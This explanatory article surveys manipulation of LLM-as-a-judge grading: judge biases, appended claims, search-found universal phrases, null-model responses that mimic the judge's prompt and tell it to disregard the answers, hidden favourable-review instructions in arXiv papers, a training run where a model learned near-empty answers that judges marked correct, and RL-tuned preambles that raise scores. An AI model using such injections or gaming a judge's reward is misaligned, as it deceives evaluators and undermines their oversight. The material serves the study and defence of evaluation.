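# Detecting manipulation of LLM-based evaluation: tuned prompts compared with edited responses

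## How language models grade each other, and where a grade can be manipulated

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having a large language model (the judge model) grade text written by a person or another model (the candidate model). It spread because most requests people make to a chatbot have no single right answer that a program could check, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same winner as an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two candidate models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. The judge is therefore least reliable in close contests,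 where a small change in its grades can change a ranking.

By 2026, judge models are used for much more than leaderboards. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarking, AI-assisted review and reinforcement learning, where the judge's score can serve as the signal that trains another model. Judges also filter data, monitor AI agents and grade steps of reasoning. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators from nine countries and the European Union describe automated grading, often by a language model, as "increasingly central" to measuring what AI can do. Using a judge model is also cheap. In the tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), a thousand pairwise verdicts from the median 2026 judge cost about $1.50. Typed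 decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, cost about 37 times less.

### One graded answer, step by step

A test item might ask how long to boil an egg. Software adds a preamble, or system prompt, before the question, giving standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant." The candidate model receives both and writes a response, such as "Boil it for seven minutes for a soft yolk or eleven for a firm one."

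A second program then assembles the judge's prompt from the question, the response and a rubric, which is the written criteria for the grade. Some rubrics describe every scoring level in detail, but the one Zheng and colleagues wrote for single answers just lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They ask the judge model for a brief explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format. For the egg answer, the judge might write two sentences and a 7. A script extracts the number, and the evaluator averages it with the numbers for all the other questions.

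Scoring one response on a scale like this is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge model receives two responses to the same question and chooses the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging is better at separating answers of similar quality, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scores are easier to collect but more likely to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. The two methods can also contradict each other. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet pick the second in a direct comparison.

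MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng's team introduced, has a pointwise version that suits experiments on manipulation. It consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge scores each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's result is the mean of all 160 scores. Later papers often refer to 160 questions over two turns. In the original results GPT-4 averaged 8.99 and GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94, so a difference of a few tenths is not trivial on this scale.

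*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a pairwise benchmark of 500 difficult questions drawn from 200,000 queries that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. The judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, and rates the pair on a five-point preference scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, which makes 1,000 judgments per candidate model. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, converts these judgments into an estimated win rate against the baseline, where a score of 50 means the two models are level.

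### The pipeline as two functions

In symbols, a pointwise evaluation is short:

c = M(p, q)

s = J(r, q, c)

The candidate model M turns a preamble p and a question q into a response c. The judge model J turns a rubric r, the question and the response into a score s. In pairwise judging, J takes two responses and returns a verdict. Both models are usually somewhat random because they sample their words, so J can give the same response a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

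The preamble appears only in the first line. The judge model never receives it, so a preamble can affect the score only through the response.

Somebody who wants a higher s without a better answer can change p, c or r. (Training the candidate model on the test questions would also work, but that is a different problem.)

Changing p is a prompt-level intervention on the candidate model. The developer who submits a model can make this change wherever they also supply the preamble. For the egg question, the change might be one added sentence asking for thorough explanations. The preamble can also be optimised automatically. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to write preambles that raise a judge's score. A preamble optimised in this way is a tuned preamble. In either case, the judge receives the candidate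 model's own unedited output.

A response-level intervention changes c by editing or replacing the finished answer, for instance by adding to the egg answer a claim that nine out of ten cooks rate it best. A developer can do this when the evaluator accepts ready-made responses. So can the author of any text that a judge model will grade, such as a researcher whose paper goes through AI-assisted review. That author has no access to p or r and can change only c. The edit stays in the text, so a filter can look for it, for example by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the wording is under a language model.

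Changing r is a prompt-level intervention on the judge model, and only the evaluator's own staff can make it. Adding a line to the rubric that rewards thoroughness raises the scores of long answers across the whole test, whether or not anyone intends it and even if the responses stay the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document what they changed, why, and how the results changed. Without that record, a change in scores caused by a reworded rubric looks like a change in the models.

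The common phrase "evaluation prompt" is ambiguous. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the judge's instructions. A team testing a chatbot's instructions may well mean the preamble. The "500 prompts" of Arena-Hard are the questions. A log entry that mentions a new evaluation prompt could therefore refer to r, p or q, and each would call for a different investigation. Calling the candidate model's instructions the "preamble" and the judge's instructions the "judge's prompt" avoids the confusion.

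### What judges reward besides quality

Manipulation is easiest where a judge model already responds to something other than quality. Researchers have catalogued many such biases, and five matter most here:

- Length: a longer answer gets a better grade even if the extra words add nothing.
- Position: in a pairwise comparison, the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.
- Cited authority: a reference to a book or an expert, even an invented one, changes the grade.
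- Claimed popularity: a note that most people prefer an answer helps that answer.
- Own style: a judge model favours text that it wrote itself.

Most of the early evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and some of it no longer holds for newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same pairwise tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in the newer judges, compared with 37 and 21 in the older ones. Claimed popularity no longer counted as a bias in any of the five. All five also mark padded answers down, whereas in 2023 GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly preferred a padded list in 91% of trials. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judge models still favoured longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Invented citations and an emotional tone still influence the 2026 judges.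 The typed decision models marked answers down for including a citation, which may be sound judgment, since the citations were fake and some were implausible.

There is less evidence that judges favor their own style. Zheng's team saw GPT-4 give its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, but thought the data too limited to call this a bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the tendency in judges that handle images as well as text. The October 2026 tests didn't measure it. They also left out pointwise scoring, so they don't show how the newest judges grade on a scale of 1 to 10.

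A manipulator's point of access determines which of these biases they can use. A preamble can change length and style directly, and it can be used to request citations from the candidate model. An edit can add almost anything. Neither developers nor authors can control position, because the evaluator's software sets the order.

### Score inflation, and why a high score proves little

Score inflation is a rise in the judge's score that a trusted reference does not confirm as a rise in quality. A trusted reference is evidence of quality from a source other than the judge, such as verified answers or ratings by people who don't know which system wrote each response.

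An experiment on Arena-Hard shows that inflation is hard to diagnose from scores alone, because innocuous instructions can also change a model's score. Li and colleagues, who developed Arena-Hard, gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B a preamble asking it to explain things with "as much detail as possible". The score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, and the average response grew from 606 to 834 tokens (words or pieces of words). A different preamble, which told the same model never to use markdown formatting, lowered the score from 44.5 to 37.5, 16 points below the score with the first preamble.

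The team then applied style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model as separate terms, so that their effect is no longer counted in a model's estimated strength. The detailed preamble lost its advantage, scoring 39.8 against 41.7 for no preamble. This suggests that the judge had favored longer answers. But style control only adjusts the same judge's verdicts statistically, so it is not a trusted reference. Some readers also want the extra detail. Blind human ratings of the two sets of answers would be better evidence.

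A score can also rise without manipulation. The rise may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same model on MT-Bench differ by several hundredths of a point. Or the new preamble may have drawn out ability that the old one left unused, which evaluators call elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers elicitation good practice, including the use of a language model to optimise the preamble, because a poorly suited prompt is a poor test of what a model can do. The main condition is that evaluators tune on one set of questions and report results on another.

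That condition protects against a preamble that fits the test questions, but not against one that fits the judge. Alazraki and colleagues met the condition by tuning their preambles on a separate question set and then testing them on MT-Bench, but the same judge model scored the answers during both tuning and testing. Legitimate elicitation and manipulation can therefore look identical in both procedure and score, and the difference is whether the answers improved.

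Evaluators who suspect manipulation need some check beyond the score, and any such check makes two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of clean responses it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of manipulated responses it misses. How much to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of checked responses that are manipulated.

Suppose a check has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, and an evaluator runs it on 1,000 responses, of which 10 are manipulated. It flags 9 of the 10 manipulated responses and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If 300 of the 1,000 were manipulated, about 89% of its flags would be correct. Evaluators seldom know what share of the responses are manipulated.

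The amount of evidence available also depends on whether an evaluator is checking a model's whole submission or a single response. A tuned preamble affects all 160 of a model's MT-Bench responses, so the evaluator can combine weak evidence across them if the check detects any signal at all. A single edited essay provides no other responses to combine.

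## Editing the response after it is written

Edits to a finished response range from an extra paragraph to a sequence of words that a computer search has optimized for one judge model. More elaborate edits do not reliably earn higher scores. The simplest edits often gain only a few hundredths of a point, but in the broadest recent comparison, a hand-written template beat every search-based method.

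### Padding and appended claims

The easiest edits exploit existing biases in judge models. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these biases affect verdicts. A language model rewrites one of two answers without changing whether it is correct, for example by padding it or adding a reference to an invented book. The judge model then compares the pair again, and the share of verdicts that stay the same is the robustness rate. Because judges are somewhat random, the team also recorded a consistency rate for repeated comparisons of unedited answers, and took the gap between the two rates as the effect of the edit.

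Across six judges from 2024, the gap for padding ranged from 2 percentage points (GPT-4o) to 11 (Qwen2-72B), and the gap for an invented citation ranged from 1 point (GPT-4-Turbo) to 24 (ChatGPT). Books and quotations swayed the judges more than web addresses did. A note that most people preferred one answer changed more verdicts, with gaps of 13 to 31 points, and the size of the claimed majority made little difference. But Ye's team put that note in the judge's instructions, which an outside author cannot edit, so the result is a poor guide to how the same claim would affect judges inside a response.

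The robustness rate also counts verdict changes in either direction, including those from some judges that turned against longer answers. The team tested padding on factual questions, where one answer was clearly better, but citations on pairs of closer quality, where verdicts change more easily.

Judges are swayed by different edits for different reasons. With fake citations, the judges gave the citation as a reason for the verdict in their written explanations. With claimed refinement, where the judge sees an earlier draft and the request to improve it, the judges never mentioned the refinement in their explanations, but their scores still changed. Showing this history raised the score from four of the six judges and lowered it from the other two, by between 0.09 and 0.29 points on average.

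Alazraki and colleagues made all of these edits directly to the responses and scored the results on MT-Bench, with Cohere's Command R+ as the judge. The popularity claim stated that 60% to 90% of people would give the answer top marks. The table shows the average of five runs for each of three candidate models. It also includes a universal phrase, a fixed sequence of words that researchers had found by search in earlier work.

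| Edit to the response | Command R7B | Command R | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 7.83 | 8.06 |
| Padding | 7.31 | 7.86 | 7.89 |
| Claimed popularity | 7.32 | 7.85 | 8.02 |
| Invented book source | 7.40 | 7.91 | 8.00 |
| Universal phrase | 7.41 | 7.92 | 8.17 |
| Claimed refinement | 7.61 | 7.95 | 8.13 |

Repeated runs varied by 0.04 to 0.10 points, so most of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance. Three of the five edits lowered the score of the strongest candidate model. Padding Command R7B's answers lowered its score by 0.27 points on the opening questions and raised it by 0.30 on the follow-ups, so its overall score barely changed. Refinement worked best for two of the three models, but some of that gain may be a real improvement because the candidate model had polished the answer.

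These small averages are compatible with the larger gaps Ye's team found. An edit that raises a score by a tenth of a point can decide a close comparison but barely change an average over 160 scores. Padding and appended claims therefore help someone who needs to win a near-tie more than someone who wants to lift a weak model up a leaderboard.

Rewording can also raise the score of a wrong answer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive language raised judges' scores for incorrect solutions on six mathematics benchmarks, by up to 8% on average. Appeals to consistency distorted the scores most. Larger judge models were not much more resistant, and the effect persisted when the judge's prompt warned against persuasion.

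### A phrase found by search

Instead of guessing which claims a judge likes, an attacker can test words by the thousand. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for one short phrase that would raise the score of any text. Their search is greedy, meaning that it fixes one word at a time:

1. Append a single word to each text in a small training set and record the judge's average score.
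2. Repeat this for every word in the vocabulary and keep the best one.
3. Hold that word fixed and search for the next, up to four words.

The training sets were tiny: 40 summaries of news articles in one task and 24 dialogue responses in the other. The team ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a small open model with three billion parameters, and then applied the phrases to new texts from the same tasks. Four words were enough to move the average score on a 5-point scale a long way:

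- Overall quality of summaries: from 3.73 to 4.74.
- Factual consistency of summaries: from 3.88 to 4.35.
- Overall quality of dialogue responses: from 2.93 to 4.63.
- Continuity of dialogue responses: from 3.02 to 4.32.

Each article had 16 competing summaries. Adding the phrase for overall quality to a summary gave it an average rank of 1.03, so it came first almost every time, however good or bad it was.

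Raina and colleagues suggest that the search finds a region of inputs that the model handles poorly and that happens to produce high scores. The pointwise phrases are mostly obscure words of praise mixed with terms similar to those in the rubric. A small judge model may process them as part of an evaluation rather than as part of the text being evaluated, though the experiment does not test that explanation.

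Most attackers cannot run thousands of trials on the judge that will grade them, so in practice they need a phrase tuned on one judge to work on another. Transfer between judges was mixed. The phrase for overall summary quality raised the average score that Llama-2-7B gave from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered GPT-3.5's average from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral-7B's from 1.92 to 1.83. The dialogue phrases transferred better, especially for continuity.

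The universal phrase in the MT-Bench table above is one of these dialogue phrases, and it gained at most 0.12 points there. Alazraki and colleagues did not tune a new phrase for their own judge because the search would have needed about four billion calls to it. Their result shows weak transfer to a new judge and a new benchmark, but does not measure how well a phrase tuned for Command R+ would have done.

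### Why comparisons resist better, and where they fail

The same search achieved little against pairwise judging. An unedited text has an average win probability of 50% by construction, and the best four-word phrases raised it to between 51% and 57%.

In pointwise scoring, the attacker needs words that raise the response's score. In a comparison, those words must make the judge prefer the edited response to whatever response it is paired with. Evaluators also usually run each comparison in both orders, so the same phrase must make the judge answer "A" when the edited response comes first and "B" when it comes second.

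Raina's team tested the second explanation by dropping the reversed comparison, so that the attacker needed only one answer from the judge. The attack did not become much stronger, as it should have if the conflict between the two orders were the main protection. The best phrase raised the edited text's win probability from 42% to 50% when that text always came first, and from 58% to 63% when it always came second. Something else about comparison provides most of the resistance, but the team did not determine what.

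A more powerful search can target the comparison directly. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, JudgeDeceiver, in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*. It looks for a sequence that makes the judge choose the attacker's response to a particular question whatever the rival responses are. The search uses gradients, which are calculated inside a model and estimate how each possible change of wording would affect the output. This is far more efficient than trying every word, but the attacker needs an open model to run it on. Al Masoud and colleagues, in their survey, describe three goals for the attack, which are to steer the verdict, work in any position, and read naturally enough to avoid suspicion. Shi and colleagues found it much more effective than hand-written injections, and demonstrated it on AI-powered search, a model's choice of software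 tools, and training with AI feedback.

Pairwise judging fails most completely when a response attacks the format of the comparison instead of competing on quality. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind MT-Bench, submitted "null models", programs that return the same text for every question. The judge was the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The first null models returned answers that merely claimed to be excellent, and they won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a pairwise benchmark of 805 instructions. They still did poorly when the team searched for a good suffix to add to the answers.

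The successful attack used a constant answer that imitated the judge's own prompt. A judge model receives the instructions, the question and both responses as one continuous text, separated only by headings and labels. The null response contained fake headings, told the judge to disregard the responses above, and then presented a fake question followed by two blank answers. The judge was then choosing between two identical blanks, and this version of GPT-4 tended to pick the first of two equal options. The fake text listed the null model's label first. Another part of the text had the same effect when the evaluator reversed the order, so swapping positions did not prevent the attack.

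This hand-built response already won 76.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the benchmark's correction for length. The team then added a prefix and improved it by random search, keeping changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. They assumed that the test questions were secret and tuned the prefix on ten questions from a public dataset. The results beat or matched the best genuine models of the time:

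| Benchmark | Type | Null model, hand-built | Null model, with search | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Pairwise | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | Pairwise | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Pointwise | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction made the AlpacaEval result worse. It gives short answers some credit back, and the null response was short, so its win rate rose from 76.9% to 86.5%. A correction that assumes honest answers can become a bonus for a dishonest one. (A constant answer is also a cheap routine test of a judge, since no sound benchmark should reward it.)

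Comparison therefore protects against edits that make a text look better, because the edited text must still look better than a rival. It protects much less against text that changes how the judge interprets the comparison.

### Near-empty answers that pass as correct

A judge can also fail without anybody designing an attack. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and returned yes or no as the reward. The model in training learned to write only a short opening that announced a solution, and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge kept marking these openings as correct.

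The team then tried ten such responses on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Some were openings like those from the collapsed run, in four languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None contained an answer, so every response a judge accepted was a false positive. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone up to 35% of the time. On a set of questions from many subjects, the average false positive rate over all ten responses was 66% for Llama-3-70B, 51% for Qwen2.5-72B and 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet averaged below 1% on the same set, but o1 reached 10.8% with one opening on another dataset.

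This mistake is surprising because the judge is given the correct answer. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones, and removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced the problem substantially. A possible explanation for both findings is that a capable judge solves the question itself, finds that its answer matches the reference, and returns yes without noticing that the response is empty. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several runs, did not reliably help.

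To make judges less vulnerable, Zhao and colleagues cut each of 20,000 answers down to its first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Judges trained on the mixture had false positive rates near zero on most tests, although none of the ten test responses appeared in the training data. They agreed with human graders just as well as before. The vulnerability seems to come from a gap in the judges' training data, which a developer can fill once somebody has found it.

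### Fifteen methods against newer judges

The figures from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because a careful evaluator would no longer choose FlanT5-xl, GPT-3.5 or the 2023 version of GPT-4 as a judge. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested ignored claims of popularity and gave padded responses lower scores. But newer judges can still be vulnerable to deliberately designed attacks. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a framework called RobustJudge and used it to test 15 attack methods on judges including GPT-5.

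The fifteen methods start from answers that people had confirmed to be poor. Eight need no feedback from the judge. These include a plain instruction to the judge, a request to ignore the earlier context, text made to look as if the grading has already finished, and a template that combines several such tricks. The other seven, including the greedy phrase and the null-model method, use a search.

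The combined template was the strongest method against all four judges in the main comparison, which used machine translation. It succeeded in 94.55% of pointwise cases and 51.06% of pairwise ones. The greedy word search and the gradient-based methods did badly, on average raising the judges' scores by less than they raised a separate measure of content quality. These searches ran on limited budgets, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better, but the result is consistent with the 2024 phrases transferring poorly. A template that exploits how judge prompts work in general transfers more easily to new judges than words fitted to one model.

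The pointwise figure needs care. Li and colleagues calculate an excess for each case:

excess = (change in the judge's score ÷ 10) − (change in content quality)

The second term comes from an automatic measure, such as similarity to a reference translation. Any excess above zero counts as a success. Added text can lower the similarity to the reference, so an attack can succeed by this definition even when the judge's score does not change. The judge has still failed in that case, because it should have given the damaged answer a lower score, but a 94.55% success rate does not mean that nearly every poor answer received a high score.

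Averaged over seven methods, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.82% of the time, but the mean excess was only 0.12, equivalent to 1.2 points on a 10-point scale. GPT-4o had the smallest mean excess of the ten judges in that test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B did much worse, with a success rate of 92.10% and a mean excess equivalent to 2.6 points. On that model, the request to ignore the earlier context produced an excess equivalent to 8.6 points. Neither reasoning models nor models trained specifically as judges had a consistent advantage.

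The strongest attack's pairwise figure of 51.06% is lower than 94.55%, but it means the judge's verdicts were no more useful than coin tosses. In each pair, the judge chose between a good reference answer and one known to be poor, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Li's team call the protection from comparison "only partial". It improved when the judge chose among more than two responses, with the largest gain from adding a third.

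The failure rate also depends on the task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the judge failed to choose the better answer in 74.0% of comparisons for summaries of computer code and 69.6% for summaries of text, against 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. A judge can check a mathematical result, but the completeness and relevance of a summary are partly matters of opinion, which makes judgments of summaries easier to manipulate. The wording of the judge's prompt also made a large difference. In translation, one attack on Llama-3.1-8B never worked under the Arena-Hard prompt but worked 73% of the time under Google's.

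Commercial services may add their own defences. RobustJudge's standard attacks produced only minor changes on PAI-Judge, a grading service from Alibaba Cloud. The researchers then optimised a flawed answer against the service's scores and appended long, repetitive, irrelevant text. The basic version's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10 depending on the length of the added text, while the premium version's fell to about 1 at some lengths and reached 8 at another. This single example shows that the weakness exists, but not how common it is.

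### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Some researchers have tried the simplest of these methods outside the laboratory. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden instructions to AI tools in 17 research papers on the preprint site arXiv, most of them in computer science. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. The instructions asked for a favourable review or told the AI tool not to mention weaknesses, and the authors had hidden them in white text or tiny type. A person reading the page would not notice the instructions, but software that extracts the text would pass them to the model along with the paper.

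*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, a commentary, counts 18 manuscripts containing hidden prompts and treats the practice as a new form of research misconduct. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the instruction as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules. Conferences had already banned reviewers from using AI tools to evaluate papers, and according to iAfrica, a Waseda professor described the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who used them anyway.

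One weakness of that defence is that an author who wanted to expose an AI-written review could have hidden a request for some odd but harmless phrase, which would identify the review without affecting its verdict. A request for praise is a poor way to detect such a review, because the result looks much like any other favourable review. The praise also benefits the author whether or not anyone is caught.

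How much the authors gained is unknown. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* cites the journal *Nature* as saying it is unclear how often AI reviewers follow such instructions. RobustJudge's results do not answer this question, since its tasks were much shorter than a research paper and a review is more than a single score.

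## Tuning the instructions given to the model under test

Alazraki and colleagues reported at NeurIPS 2025 that tuned preambles raised the judge's score for all three candidate models they tried, by 0.16 to 0.64 points on MT-Bench. Later studies with other optimisers also found gains, but only some of those gains came with better answers, so there is a dispute about whether tuning a preamble is cheating.

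### How the preamble writer learns

The method adds a third model, a small preamble writer, to the usual candidate and judge. Training repeats one cycle over many questions:

1. The preamble writer receives a question and writes two different preambles for it.
2. The candidate model answers the question twice, once with each preamble.
3. The judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10.
4. The training algorithm compares the two scores and makes preambles like the more successful one more likely.

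Training changes only the preamble writer and keeps the weights of the candidate and judge models frozen. At test time, the writer produces one new preamble for each question.

The writer also receives a fixed instruction to give general advice to a student who wants a high mark and not to reveal the answer. The researchers included the ban on revealing the answer because the writer tended to answer the question in early trials. Without the ban, the test would have partly measured the writer's knowledge.

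Alazraki and colleagues give several reasons for training a small instruction writer rather than training the candidate model directly on the judge's scores, which would be simpler. The small writer costs less to train than a large candidate. The candidate keeps its existing abilities and is less likely to change its style noticeably. The method also works on models available only through a paid interface, and one trained writer can serve several candidates. The judge calls for a training run cost about $500, which a small company could afford.

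As before, p is the preamble, q the question and c the candidate's response. Write π for the preamble writer, i for its fixed instruction and R(q, c) for the judge's score. Training tries to maximise this quantity:

V(π) = E_q E_p E_c [ R(q, c) ]

Each E is an average. The first is over the training questions, the second over the preambles the writer might produce for a question, and the third over the responses the candidate might give. The preamble p does not appear inside R because the judge never sees it. Correctness counts only to the extent that the judge's score reflects it.

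Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so the algorithm works with pairs. Take two preambles for the same question, p and p′, and the responses that followed, c and c′. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

L = ( R(q, c) − R(q, c′) − β [ d(p) − d(p′) ] )²

where d(p) = ln [ π(p | i, q) / π_ref(p | i, q) ].

- R(q, c) − R(q, c′) is the judge's preference for the first response, in points.
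- π_ref is the preamble writer as it was before training.
- d(p) measures how much training has changed the probability of writing p. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive if p has become more likely.
- β sets how much change in the writer one point of score can justify.

Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg. Preamble p asks for labelled steps, and p′ asks for a single sentence. To use invented numbers, the judge scores the two answers 8 and 6, and β is 0.5. Before training, d is zero for both preambles, so the loss is (8 − 6)² = 4. Training reduces it by making p more likely and p′ less likely. When p is 2.7 times as likely as before training, and p′ is 2.7 times less likely, d(p) is 1 and d(p′) is −1. The loss is then (2 − 0.5 × 2)² = 1.

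The loss reaches zero when d(p) and d(p′) differ by 4, at which point the odds of writing p rather than p′ have grown about 55-fold. Any further shift would raise the loss again, which is how β keeps the writer from producing only one preamble that happened to score well. With β at 0.25 instead, the loss would reach zero only after the odds had grown about 3,000-fold.

Alazraki and colleagues kept β low, reasoning that a preamble does not have to read well to work. Some of the resulting preambles were unreadable. They adapted the loss from Contrastive Policy Gradient, which suits this task because it accepts any numerical score as a reward. Many alternatives either need a second trained model to estimate rewards or accept only a choice between two outputs.

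β restrains the wording of the preamble and nothing else. A preamble close to ordinary English can still change the candidate's answers a great deal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, draws this distinction for tuned prompts in general: a limit on the text of an instruction is not a limit on the behaviour that follows from it.

### The gains on MT-Bench

The researchers trained three preamble writers, each paired with one candidate model, and used Command R+ as the judge for all three. For each candidate, the table compares the results using the trained preamble writer with those of the plain candidate and those of the highest-scoring edit to its finished responses. The intervals come from paired bootstrapping, which recalculates the average gain on many random resamples of the data.

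| Candidate model | Plain | Best edit | Tuned preamble | Gain over plain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 0.64 | 0.22 to 1.00 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 7.95 | 8.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.17 | 8.22 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.59 |

All three intervals exclude zero, though Llama's only barely does. The intervals for Command R and Llama look odd because the average gain is near the bottom of each, whereas a bootstrap interval is usually roughly centered on it. The calculation may have used something other than the five-run averages in the table, but the paper doesn't explain this.

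These gains are large enough to reorder a leaderboard. With a tuned preamble, Command R7B scores higher than plain Command R, a model several times its size, and Command R scores higher than plain Llama 3.1 70B. If all three models had tuned preambles, they would return to their original order, but the gap between first and last would shrink from 0.77 points to 0.29.

Although the training questions were all single-turn, scores rose at least as much on MT-Bench's follow-up questions as on its opening questions. Command R7B's score rose by 0.61 on opening questions and 0.67 on follow-ups, and Llama's rose by 0.09 and 0.24.

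Mathematics, coding and reasoning together account for 95% of Command R7B's overall gain on MT-Bench, which has eight subject areas with 20 scores each. Mathematics alone accounts for 60%, with its average score rising from 3.43 to 6.51. In the other five areas, the plain model already averaged about 8.5 or more, which left little room for improvement, and none of their scores changed by more than 0.16.

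Llama's gain came entirely from reasoning questions, where its score rose from 5.19 to 6.64. Its scores in mathematics and coding fell by 0.25 and 0.21, and its average over the seven areas other than reasoning did not rise. Because the gain depends on 20 scores, it is weak evidence for a general effect on strong models.

The jump in mathematics scores is the most suspicious result in the experiment, because the judge had reference answers for those questions and the candidate's final answers were correct no more often than before. Alazraki and colleagues attribute the higher scores to better structure and presentation, such as working set out under headings.

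The comparison with edits is uneven because the preamble writer trained on Command R+'s own scores, while nobody had tuned the five edits for that judge. Even so, for Llama the tuned preamble beat the four-word universal phrase by only 0.05 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. In coding, presenting an answer as a refined draft beat the tuned preamble for all three candidates.

The baselines did not include null models, which had reached 9.55 on the first turn of MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tuned preambles are the strongest known way to raise a judge's score, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the judges differ. Tuned preambles are more of a practical worry despite their smaller gain, because they leave a working chatbot with readable answers, while a null model is useless as a product and obvious to anyone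 who reads its output.

### Unfamiliar candidates and judges

A preamble writer trained for one candidate also worked for others. Llama scored 8.21 with the writer trained for Command R7B and 8.19 with the one trained for Command R, almost the same as the 8.22 it scored with its own. Command R gained 0.14 to 0.18 points with writers trained for other models, about half its gain with its own writer. The weakest combination was Command R7B with Llama's writer, which scored 7.40, compared with 7.29 for the plain model.

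Transfer to other judges matters more, since a developer may not know which model will grade the submission. The researchers tested this by having three judges that were not used in training score Command R7B's answers.

| Judge model | Plain | Claimed refinement | Universal phrase | Tuned preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 7.71 | 7.33 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.39 | 6.06 | 6.71 |
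| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.02 | 9.18 | 8.94 | 9.44 |

The tuned preambles raised the scores from every judge, by 0.31 to 0.49 points, while most of the edits lowered them. Padding caused an especially large drop with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, from 6.40 to 5.61. The preambles evidently lead to answers with some quality that judge models from several companies reward, whereas a phrase fitted to one model's quirks usually doesn't work on others. The judges may share a bias, or the answers may really be better, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

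The result on Arena-Hard was weaker. The score rose from 58.3 to 61.8 with Command R+ as the judge, but only from 27.6 to 28.8 with GPT-4, the benchmark's usual judge at the time. Both GPT-4 scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, so that gain could easily be due to chance. Arena-Hard uses pairwise judging, which resists other kinds of manipulation and may resist this one too. But the questions and the judge also changed, so the cause of the weaker result is unclear.

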